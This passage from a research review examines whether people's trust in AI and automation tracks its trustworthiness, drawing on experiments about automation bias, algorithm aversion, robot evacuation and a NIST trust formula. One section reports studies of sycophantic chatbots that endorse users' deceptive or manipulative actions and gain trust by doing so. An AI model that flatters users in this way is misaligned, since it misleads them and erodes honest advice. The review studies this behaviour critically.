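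People do not judge reliability perfectly, though. In an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, people used an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some of them that it was 60% reliable, some 75% and some 90%. The first two groups underestimated its reliability, even though the second had heard the correct figure, while the third estimated it more accurately. What people had heard about the aid still affected their estimates after they had used it.

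*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) provides the clearest evidence against a simple link between reliability and trust. Participants looked at images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and decided which colour was more common. An automated aid then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. Over 300 trials in six blocks, the aid's reliability rose by 10 percentage points per block from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Every ten trials, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

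Holland and colleagues analysed results from 80 people and found no detectable change in trust in either group. In an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues with a similar task, trust fell both when the aid got worse and when it got better. These results conflict with the idea that people always trust a system more as it improves.

People's behaviour seemed more sensitive to the aid's performance than their ratings were. Holland and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer after initially disagreeing with it. This rate tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it deteriorated. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on a system can change without any change in their trust.

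Another possible explanation is that people did not respond to the aid's reliability at all. Suppose a participant is initially right on 70% of images. When she and the aid disagree, she switches 60% of the time if her first answer was wrong but only 40% of the time if it was right, because she tends to feel less sure of her wrong answers. With an aid that is right half the time, she will switch on 46% of disagreements. With a perfect aid, her first answer is wrong in every disagreement, so she will switch on 60% of them. Her switching rate rises by 14 percentage points even though her policy is the same and she may have noticed nothing about the aid.

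### Railway signallers and soldiers

Most participants in these experiments were using an unfamiliar system and had little to lose if it failed. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied experienced railway signallers in the United Kingdom who work with an automated system that sets routes for trains. The system does not announce which route it will set next, so signallers have to decide whether to wait for it or set the route themselves. Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer recorded what each signaller was doing. The signallers then answered a questionnaire.

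The signallers who intervened least reported more trust in the system than those who intervened most, which agrees with the laboratory experiments on trust and use. However, the two groups did not differ in how competent they thought the system was, and their answers differed on only one of the questions about reliability and competence. Their answers about understanding differed more consistently. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they knew how the system worked and why it made its decisions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than reliability in real workplaces where safety is critical.

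This conclusion goes further than the evidence. All the signallers used the same type of system, so the study could not show what would happen if it became more or less reliable. The comparison between high and low intervention also included only 13 people. Balfe and colleagues compared groups on 19 statements for each of three activities, making 57 tests. About three of these would be significant by chance if the groups did not differ. They found nine, so chance might explain some of them but is unlikely to explain them all.

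Other answers suggest that the signallers did respond to performance. They all agreed that the system worked well under normal conditions, and strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral on average. They rarely turned the system off, but often overruled it on particular decisions. Balfe and colleagues think the signallers may have learned which situations the system could handle and adjusted their trust accordingly. If so, each signaller's trust followed the system's performance, even though differences in trust between signallers had more to do with their understanding of the system.

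Hancock and colleagues also mention SWORD, an armed robot that the American military sent to Iraq in 2007. Technical malfunctions had caused it to move unexpectedly, and soldiers did not trust it to operate safely and never used it in the field. Their distrust seems reasonable, and in this case poor performance prevented both trust and use. But this is only one case, and the same article describes a bomb disposal unit that gave its successful robot promotions and Purple Hearts, which suggests that the unit was attached to the robot and did not merely judge it reliable.

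### When people can learn from experience

The pasteurisation experiments and the colour task had such different results partly because they gave people different opportunities to learn. The dairy operators ran the same plant many times and could see whether the milk was the right temperature. In the colour task, participants could barely tell which colour was more common, and Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. When the aid disagreed with them, they could not easily tell whether they or the aid was wrong.

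Feedback helps only if people can connect it with the right system. Zhang and colleagues gave students aids that were right 82% or 50% of the time and told them after each trial how they had done. At first, each aid had its own session and its own avatar. When the researchers mixed aids of different reliability at random, reliability made less difference to the students' performance. The experiments measured the speed and accuracy of decisions, not trust, but the same problem would probably affect trust, because people who cannot tell which AI system produced an answer have little chance of learning which one to trust.

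The orange juice experiment shows how an interface can make performance easier to notice. Some participants heard continuous sounds that changed with the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise. Trust responded faster to faults when the sounds were meaningful. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who hears meaningful sounds corrects half the error in her estimate of the automation's performance at each step, while one who hears noise corrects only a tenth. If performance drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the first operator's estimate falls to 0.6 and her trust to 0.75. The second operator's estimate falls only to 0.84 and her trust to 0.87. The same fault initially reduces trust five times as much when the operator can hear it.

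People therefore match their trust to a system's performance best when they use it repeatedly, find out quickly whether it was right and can recognise its errors. Many uses of AI do not meet these conditions. A patient may encounter a diagnostic tool only once, and someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may not know for years whether the advice was good.

Even under good conditions, people may not notice a modest improvement. Experimenters often compare very different levels of reliability, such as 50% and 82%, but a developer might work for a year to raise a diagnostic tool's accuracy from 90% to 95%. A doctor who checks 20 scans with each version will see, on average, two errors from the old version and one from the new. The new version has about a 39% chance of making at least as many errors on her scans as the old one. If it does, her experience will give her no reason to trust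 it more.

### Accuracy and the other requirements

These experiments mostly concern accuracy, reliability and faults, but the guidelines also require fairness, privacy and accountability. Evidence that people trust an accurate system more does not show that they would trust a fairer or more private one more.

In some of the dairy experiments, operators rated "responsibility", which Muir included in her definition of trust. In Jieun Lee's adaptation of the question, this meant how far the pump "perform[s] the task it was designed to do". A pump can be responsible in this non-moral sense without anyone being accountable for it, so Muir and Moray's finding that perceived competence mattered most does not show that people care less about ethics.

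The link may be weaker for these other requirements, because people have fewer chances to observe them. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy men and 30% of creditworthy women. Each applicant sees only one decision. Seven out of ten creditworthy women get their loans and notice nothing wrong, and a woman who is rejected cannot tell whether the bank would have accepted a man in her position. If the bank corrects the bias, its system becomes more trustworthy, but customers would have to learn about the change from an auditor, a journalist or the bank.

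Privacy is even harder to observe, because a system can give excellent advice while leaking its users' data. Accountability may become visible only when something goes wrong and a user tries to find out who will compensate her. If a researcher told participants that one system protects their data and another doesn't, and then measured their trust, the experiment would test their response to that statement. In the dairy experiments, by contrast, operators could discover a fault for themselves.

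The guidelines' requirements can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a company stops collecting patients' addresses to protect their privacy, and its diagnostic tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The company might reasonably consider the new version more trustworthy overall. But if doctors judge the tool only by the errors they see, they will tend to trust it less. In this case, the evidence that trust follows performance would count against the assumption that trust depends on trustworthiness, even though it supports that assumption when accuracy improves.

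Explainability is a partial exception, because the railway study links understanding with trust. Signallers who understood their system better intervened less, and those who intervened less trusted it more. But Balfe and colleagues did not give some signallers a more understandable system than others. Signallers who already trusted the system may have taken more interest in how it worked, or may have been more willing to say that they understood it.

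## Evidence that trust departs from performance

Cases where people trust an untrustworthy system count against the claim that trustworthiness is necessary for trust, and cases where they distrust a trustworthy one count against the claim that it is sufficient. The weaker claim that greater trustworthiness usually makes trust more likely can still be true if such cases are uncommon or if people correct their mistakes with experience.

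### Following a faulty robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just got lost. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly college students who did not know what the experiment was about. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer read an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had both come in through.

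In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller trials with worse failures. Some heard from an experimenter that the robot had broken down, and others saw it point to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. That means 11 of the 16 in the smaller trials followed it.

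These figures measure reliance rather than trust, and a person in a smoky corridor might follow a robot she does not trust because she has no better idea. Some volunteers may also have guessed that the fire was not real. The groups were also small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, there would be about a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) that all 13 volunteers in that group would follow it.

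Members of the same team got the opposite result in an experiment without smoke. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people online to find their way out of a virtual maze, with a robot guide if they wanted one. Some robots went straight to the exit, some wandered for 90 seconds, and some stopped in a corner with no exit. Poor guidance cut reported trust by 53%, and reported trust correlated strongly (0.745) with the decision to use the robot.

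The researchers suggest that the robot in the smoke became an authority figure. People in the maze also had to decide in advance whether they wanted a guide, whereas the volunteers in the corridor found one already pointing the way. Performance may therefore affect trust mainly when people have time to think about it. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), by the same research group, acknowledges that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. After the fire experiment, Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said that the more important question might now be how to stop people from trusting rescue robots too much.

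### Automation bias

People also follow machines too readily when there is no emergency and they could easily check. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it (errors of commission).

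Wrong advice that radiologists think comes from AI can mislead even those with years of experience, although experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

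Automation bias is weaker evidence against the premise than the robot case. Skitka's aid was usually right, so people had good reason to trust it in general. Their mistake was a lack of specificity, because they trusted it just as much when it was wrong. Better performance may make this mistake more common, since people have less reason to check a machine that rarely fails. An answer therefore need not be trustworthy for people to accept it, but they may accept it partly because the machine has a good overall record.

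### Answers that people cannot judge

Unlike the radiologists, who could examine the image themselves, most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no comparable way to check its answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 medical questions that doctors had answered on a telemedicine website and generated new answers with GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers used these ratings to label each answer as high or low accuracy.

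In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with answers, without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written each one. On a five-point scale, they rated the trustworthiness of accurate AI answers at 4.26, inaccurate AI answers at 4.06 and doctors' answers at 3.85. The difference between the last two ratings was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that people trusted inaccurate AI answers more than doctors' answers. People were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of advice.

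The most relevant comparison for the premise is between the AI's accurate and inaccurate answers. Readers' ratings of the two differed by only 0.2 points, so accuracy seems to have made little difference to them. But some of the answers labelled "low accuracy" may not have been bad. An answer got this label even if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some readers may therefore have been right to trust answers that the researchers counted as inaccurate.

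Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had a firmer standard because their questions had known answers. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from three language models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the correct answer the higher probability only about 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the models' internal probabilities achieved 75% to 78%.

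Participants were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". A developer could therefore increase people's confidence in a model by making its explanations longer, without making it more accurate.

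On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a model's normal performance would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so bad at telling which answers were wrong. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 or the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, but their mistakes are not necessarily easier to recognise.

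### Flattering chatbots

In these experiments, accuracy had little effect on trust. Flattery may be stronger evidence against the premise, because it can make people trust the worse of two advisers more. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions, on average, about 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

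Two experiments then tested the effects of this behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum, whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that sided with either the writer or the forum's readers. In the other, 800 people had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to justify or to criticise the user's actions.

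| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its capability and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morality and integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

People the AI flattered were no less likely than the others to call it objective or fair. They seem to have taken its agreement as a sign of good judgement rather than an attempt to please them.

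The comparison is flawed, particularly in the second experiment, where the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. An honest adviser would sometimes take the user's side. People may have trusted the flattering chatbot more only because the other one was unfair to them, and an experiment with a balanced chatbot might find a smaller difference. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the flattery may have been correct. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people trusted worse advice, since the forum's readers had agreed on who was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

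Because developers use people's ratings to train models, even a small preference for flattery could make models more likely to agree with users. A company that judged its product by how much users trusted it would then have a reason to make the product less trustworthy, the opposite of the guidelines' intended effect.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

People can also distrust a system that deserves trust. In five studies with more than 2,300 participants, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, usually themselves. One task was to predict how well business students had done on their course, and another was to rank American states by number of airline passengers. The model was better at both. Its average error in the airline task was about four places, compared with about eight for the participants.

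Before betting, some participants saw the model's forecasts and the correct answers, some made their own forecasts and learned how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even the people who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform.

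Participants' estimates in the first study help explain this. Participants earned money when a forecast fell within 5 percentiles of a student's true result, and they estimated how often the model's forecasts and their own would be that accurate.

| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who saw no results | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who saw only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
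| Estimate by people who saw both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual result | 18% | 14% |

People who had not seen the model's results greatly overestimated its performance. Seeing the results brought estimates closer to the truth. But people who saw only the model's mistakes came to think they could do better themselves, because they were comparing a model they had watched fail with their own untested forecasting. People may make the same comparison when they read about an AI system's errors but not those of the doctors it might assist.

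Participants who saw both sets of results estimated, on average, that the model would succeed 5 percentage points more often than they would, close to the real difference of 4. Yet they expressed no more confidence in the model than in themselves, and most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. The guidelines rest on the assumption that people will notice when a system is trustworthy and therefore trust it. Here, people noticed that the model performed better, but this did not lead to greater trust in it.

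Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose a model that was many times better than its human rivals. Their participants also had to choose one forecaster for all the official forecasts, so they could not accept the model's advice on some cases and overrule it on others. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. Apparent distrust of a model may therefore be partly a reluctance to give up control.

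### Explaining why a machine makes mistakes

People can also come to distrust simpler aids after an error. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students slides of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with an automated aid giving its own answer. The students expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. But students who had learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more.

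The explanation also increased trust when the aid did not deserve it. Knowing why a machine fails does not tell a user how often it fails. If a doctor learns that a tool misreads blurred scans, she can check those herself and be justified in trusting the tool more on sharp ones. But an explanation that does not help her predict the errors only makes them seem less alarming. The same sentence in a user manual could therefore lead some people to trust a machine too much, even if it corrects the unwarranted distrust of others.

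People can also ignore good advice because they are too sure of themselves. MeriTalk's *When the stakes are high will people trust AI* describes experiments by the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which people preferred their own judgement even when an AI system's advice was perfect. Nextgov's *Trust Me, I’m An Artificial Intelligence From Washington* (2019) reports that players who said they knew the game mostly ignored their AI partner and did significantly worse than players who said they knew less. Those who had said beforehand that they were likely to trust an AI used it less than those who were unsure.

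### When people prefer algorithms

Other experiments seem to show the reverse of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) had people make an estimate, see some advice and then revise the estimate. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Ryan Kennedy, Philip Waggoner and Matthew Ward (2022) also found in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* that people gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice.

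These results conflict less with Dietvorst's than they appear to, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had seen no results were also more confident in the model than in themselves. Both sets of experiments therefore suggest that people start with a good opinion of algorithms, and Dietvorst's show that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

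People's trust in an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Logg and her colleagues found that people preferred an algorithm's estimate less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was someone else's. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. People may think an algorithm is a better adviser than another person and still trust their own judgment more.

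The way researchers measure reliance adds to the apparent conflict. Suppose a woman guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 70 kilograms, and she is then advised that he weighs 80. She revises her guess to 74 if the advice comes from an algorithm, but only to 73 if it comes from a person. A researcher who measures the weight she gives to advice will find that she prefers an algorithm's advice to a person's. But in both cases she stays closer to her own guess, and if she had to bet on either her guess or the algorithm's, she would probably choose her own.

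Expertise also helps explain this. In Logg's experiments, professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This matches the Army's finding about experienced players.

In Logg's basic comparison, people trusted advice of the same quality more when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, so the extra trust came from the label. A preference for algorithms therefore does not itself support the premise that trust depends on trustworthiness. People might reasonably trust algorithms more because algorithms have often proved accurate in the past, but they will trust a bad algorithm as much as a good one until they learn to tell them apart.

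### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

A defender of the premise could reply that most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. People might start with too much or too little trust and correct it as they use a system. The operators of the simulated dairy, who worked over three days, lost trust after a fault and regained much of it later.

Some evidence supports this reply. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes an experiment in which people watched a robot make an error. They kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no further mistakes, but their ratings slowly improved. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* (2021), Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues had people forecast the direction of a share price 40 times. They could leave a forecast to an algorithm that was right 70% of the time, while their own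 forecasts were little better than guesses. They became less averse to the algorithm as they gained experience.

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) had 51 people drive the same stretch of simulated motorway three times over six weeks. Everyone used the same adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front but cannot handle every situation. One group had read an accurate description of the system, another a description that left out its problems, and a third a description of problems that never occurred.

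With practice, all three groups came to hold similar and more accurate beliefs about what the system could do, but six weeks later their trust still depended on what they had read at the start. Trust rose steadily among drivers who had read the accurate description and, from a lower starting level, among those who had expected problems that never came. Among drivers who had not been warned of the real problems, trust kept falling and did not recover. This fits Dzindolet's finding that people forgive errors more easily when they know why a machine might make them.

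Experience with a task, as distinct from experience with a machine, has mixed effects. It gave the senior radiologists some protection against bad suggestions, because they knew enough to notice that something was wrong. But it made professional forecasters and experienced players too ready to dismiss good advice.

### Errors that users never discover

The drivers could see when the cruise control failed, and the share-price forecasters could see whether the price rose. Users of a chatbot often cannot tell whether its answer is right. Suppose a woman asks two chatbots 100 questions each. The first answers 20 wrongly, but she discovers only 5 of these errors, so it seems to her 95% accurate. The second answers 30 wrongly, but its errors are more plausible and she discovers only 3, so it seems 97% accurate. As she keeps using both, she will become more confident that the second chatbot is more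 accurate, even though it makes more errors.

In Gao and Lee's model, trust moves towards perceived performance, so repeated use brings trust into line with real performance only if people perceive that performance correctly. The finding that people are more confident in longer explanations suggests that they often misjudge it. Feedback from daily life can also mislead them. Suppose 80% of people with a minor complaint recover without advice, bad advice has no effect, and good advice raises the recovery rate to 90%. Someone who follows bad advice will still usually recover, and may credit the chatbot.

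Advice about personal conflicts is even harder to check. If a chatbot tells a man that he owes his brother no apology, and he does not apologize, he will not find out how his brother would have responded. If the two stop speaking, he can take this as further proof that his brother is unreasonable. The flattery also makes him more certain that he was right, so he is less likely to seek a second opinion.

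Knowing that an answer is doubtful may not be enough to help people choose a better one either. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a model's answers when its wording matched its internal confidence, for example when it said "I am not sure" at low confidence. Yet their own choices on the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. When participants overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's own answers to those questions.

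Too little trust can be just as persistent because, as Lee and See pointed out, people who stop using a system get little new evidence about it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. The algorithms may not have caused the difference, since better-run firms may be more likely to adopt them. But a firm that never tries an algorithm has little chance of learning from its own experience whether one would help.

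Some organisations can measure a tool's performance in ways that individual users cannot. A hospital could compare a tool's readings with the later diagnoses of thousands of patients, and find errors the patients never noticed and successes a sceptical doctor never saw. The patients and the doctor would then be judging the tool by the hospital's report rather than their own experience, and would have to decide whether to believe the report.

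## How people judge trustworthiness from what they can see

A doctor who reads a hospital's report on a diagnostic tool infers from it how far she can depend on the tool. She does the same when she watches the tool read ten scans or hears a colleague praise it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), argue that people can judge a system only from such observable signs, which they call cues. A cue can be almost anything, including a test result, an explanation, a crash, a company's logo or the look of the interface.

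If they are right, improving a system affects trust only if the improvement changes a cue that people notice and interpret correctly. This could explain why trust follows performance in some experiments and not in others.

### A model from the psychology of personality

People judge qualities in each other that they cannot observe. Someone might conclude that a stranger is extraverted because he is talkative and wears bright clothes. The psychologists Egon Brunswik and David Funder developed models of how people make such judgements and when they get them right. Schlicker and colleagues apply these models to AI.

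They distinguish a system's characteristics, such as 85% accuracy on a certain set of images, from its trustworthiness, which is how well those characteristics meet a person's standards for a particular task. A novice who would be less than 85% accurate alone might reasonably depend on the system, while a specialist might need it to reach 95%. A system can also perform differently for two people with the same standards, as when a melanoma detector works better on light skin than on dark skin.

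Schlicker and colleagues compare a person's standards to a checklist. She ticks the requirements she thinks the system meets, crosses out those she thinks it fails, and leaves the rest blank. Her judgement is accurate if she has marked the list as she would with perfect information. The blanks matter because two people can have the same lukewarm opinion of a system for different reasons. One may know its faults well, while the other knows almost nothing about it and would probably change her mind more easily.

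Under this definition, if the specialist decides that 85% is good enough after all, the system becomes more trustworthy for her although nothing about it has changed. Schlicker and colleagues accept this odd consequence. It is reasonable if she had been expecting perfection, but it also means that a company could make its product more trustworthy by persuading customers to care less about their privacy. To test the premise behind the guidelines, researchers should therefore hold people's standards fixed and change the system.

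### Four ways to misjudge a system

In the model, how accurately people judge a system's trustworthiness depends on whether the cues are relevant and available, and whether people detect them and use them well. If any of these conditions is not met, people's trust may not match the system's trustworthiness.

A cue's relevance is how closely it correlates with actual trustworthiness. Results from a good test are highly relevant, and a brand's popularity is usually less so. A humanlike voice may be completely irrelevant, since a developer can add one to any system. Someone may therefore trust an incompetent assistant because it sounds warm and confident.

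A relevant cue is useless if people cannot access it. The quality of a medical tool's training data may reveal a lot about where the tool will fail, but the doctors who use the tool often cannot find out how good that data is.

Even when a cue is available, people may not detect it. A company might describe its training data on a page reachable only through a faint link at the bottom of the screen. People who are rushed or distracted miss more cues, and what they notice also depends on what they care about. Someone who worries about privacy may read terms of service that other people accept without reading.

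Finally, people may notice a relevant cue and use it badly. Lay people tend to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests. Suppose a tool was right on 950 of 1,000 test scans, and a doctor then sees it misread two of her first five. If her scans are like the test scans, the tool's combined record is still almost 95% (953 of 1,005), but she may conclude that it is unreliable. People also give more weight to early errors than to late ones.

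A weakness at any one step limits how closely people's judgements can track trustworthiness. Suppose a doctor judges diagnostic tools only by their published test results, which correlate at 0.8 with the tools' actual trustworthiness. If her judgements correlate at 0.5 with the test results, they correlate at only 0.4 with trustworthiness (0.8 × 0.5). A colleague judges tools only by their brand, which correlates at 0.2 with trustworthiness. His judgements correlate at 0.9 with brand, but at only 0.18 with trustworthiness (0.2 × 0.9). These figures are invented, but they show that people can respond strongly to what they see and only weakly to how trustworthy a system is.

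The model fits much of the mixed evidence. Operators of the simulated dairy could see the milk's temperature, a relevant cue that was hard to miss. People in the colour task had no good way to tell whether they or the aid had been right, so the relevant cue was barely available. Participants who abandoned a better forecaster had seen its errors but used this information badly. People who trusted chatbots for their flattery or long explanations relied on cues of little relevance.

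However, the model can explain almost any result after the fact, because researchers can say the cues worked when trust follows performance and that one of the steps failed when it doesn't. To test the model, they would have to measure the steps separately, for example by asking doctors whether they noticed a test result before asking how they interpreted it.

### Judgements passed from person to person

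Most people learn about AI systems partly from others. Schlicker and colleagues call information directly from a system a primary cue, and information from someone else's assessment a secondary cue. For example, a designer tests a tool and writes a manual, a certifying body reads the manual and issues a label, a hospital manager buys the tool, and a nurse tells a new doctor that everybody likes it. Secondary cues save a lot of work because few people have the time or expertise to test a system themselves.

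Each person in the chain can leave out something that the next person needs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a tool declares all 1,000 healthy. The tool is 95% accurate, but it misses every patient who has the disease. If the designer publishes only the accuracy figure, a manager who relies on it cannot discover this. Secondary cues can also be deliberately false, as when Volkswagen supplied fraudulent data on its cars' emissions.

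People may also have different standards without realising it. A manager may call a tool trustworthy and buy it because it cuts costs, and doctors may take the purchase as a sign that the tool is good for patients. Agreement between several people can also be misleading when their opinions come from the same source. If five colleagues praise a tool because they all read the same press release, the doctor who listens to them has only one cue.

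Users can also pass cues back to the designers. A user who reports a fault gives the designers a reason to think less of their system and to repair it, so people's judgements of a system can change how trustworthy it is.

### An equation for trust

Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to quantify the relationship between trustworthiness and trust. The paper was a draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, which withdrew it in January 2023 without giving a reason. Stanton and Jensen warn that users will not automatically trust a system because someone has declared it trustworthy. They call a system's technical characteristics "necessary but not sufficient for trust".

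Their basic formula is:

trust = user trust potential × user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

User trust potential is a person's tendency to trust AI in general. User experience is how efficient, effective and pleasant the system is to use. All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and their product represents how likely the person is to trust the system with a given task. Stanton and Jensen chose multiplication only as an illustration and say the real relationship needs research.

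Perceived technical trustworthiness is a sum over nine characteristics:

perceived technical trustworthiness = sum of (pertinence × sufficiency)

Pertinence is how much a characteristic matters to the user in this situation. Stanton and Jensen calculate it by dividing the user's rating of the characteristic's importance by the total of the ratings for all nine characteristics, so the weights add up to 1. Sufficiency is whether the system is good enough in that respect. It equals the characteristic's measured value divided by the situation's risk on a scale from 1 to 10.

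In the draft's example, a doctor uses an AI system for diagnosis in a critical care unit, where the risk is 10. The printed weights do not match the doctor's ratings. The ratings add up to 65, so a rating of 9 should have a weight of 0.138 (9 ÷ 65), but the draft has 0.12.

| Characteristic | Importance to the doctor | Weight in the draft | Correct weight | Measured value | Importance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
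| Accuracy | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 90% | 8.10 |
| Reliability | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 95% | 8.55 |
| Resiliency | 9 | 0.12 | 0.138 | 85% | 7.65 |
| Objectivity | 3 | 0.07 | 0.046 | 100% | 3.00 |
| Security | 3 | 0.07 | 0.046 | 99% | 2.97 |
| Explainability | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 75% | 7.50 |
| Safety | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 85% | 8.50 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0.15 | 0.154 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Privacy | 2 | 0.03 | 0.031 | 80% | 1.60 |
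| Total | 65 | 0.98 | 1 | | 47.87 |

With the correct weights, the system's average score is 0.736 (47.87 ÷ 65). Dividing by the risk of 10 gives a perceived technical trustworthiness of 0.0736. The draft's weights would give 0.0727, so the mistake makes little difference to the total.

The formula does not support the claim that the characteristics are necessary. This doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating and the system scores 0% on it, but she still trusts the system to some extent because its other qualities make up for this. If the characteristics were necessary, a zero on any of them would reduce trust to zero, as it would if the formula multiplied them, for example.

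The treatment of risk is also doubtful. Stanton and Jensen's other example is a student using a music recommender, where the risk is only 2. The recommender scores 0% on objectivity, accountability and privacy, and its weighted average of 0.576 is well below the medical system's. Yet its perceived technical trustworthiness is 0.288, about four times the medical system's. People do demand more of a medical system than of a music app. But when the risk is 10, even a flawless system cannot score above 0.1, so the most trusting doctor with a perfect interface would have only a one in ten chance of trusting it. Mayer and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping trust and risk separate and comparing them when a person decides whether to act.

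### Improving only the interface

The draft's medical example stops short of a final figure for trust. Suppose two doctors use the system. Dr Evans has a trust potential of 0.8 and gives the ratings in the table. Dr Farouk has a trust potential of 0.5 and cares only about accuracy and accountability, which she weights equally. For her, the perceived technical trustworthiness is 0.045 ((0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0%) ÷ 10). The interface is clumsy, and user experience is 0.6 for both doctors. The manufacturer then redesigns only the screens, which raises user experience to 0.9.

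| | Dr Evans | Dr Farouk |
|---|---|---|
| User trust potential | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Perceived technical trustworthiness | 0.0736 | 0.0450 |
| Trust with the old interface (0.6) | 0.0354 | 0.0135 |
| Trust with the new interface (0.9) | 0.0530 | 0.0203 |

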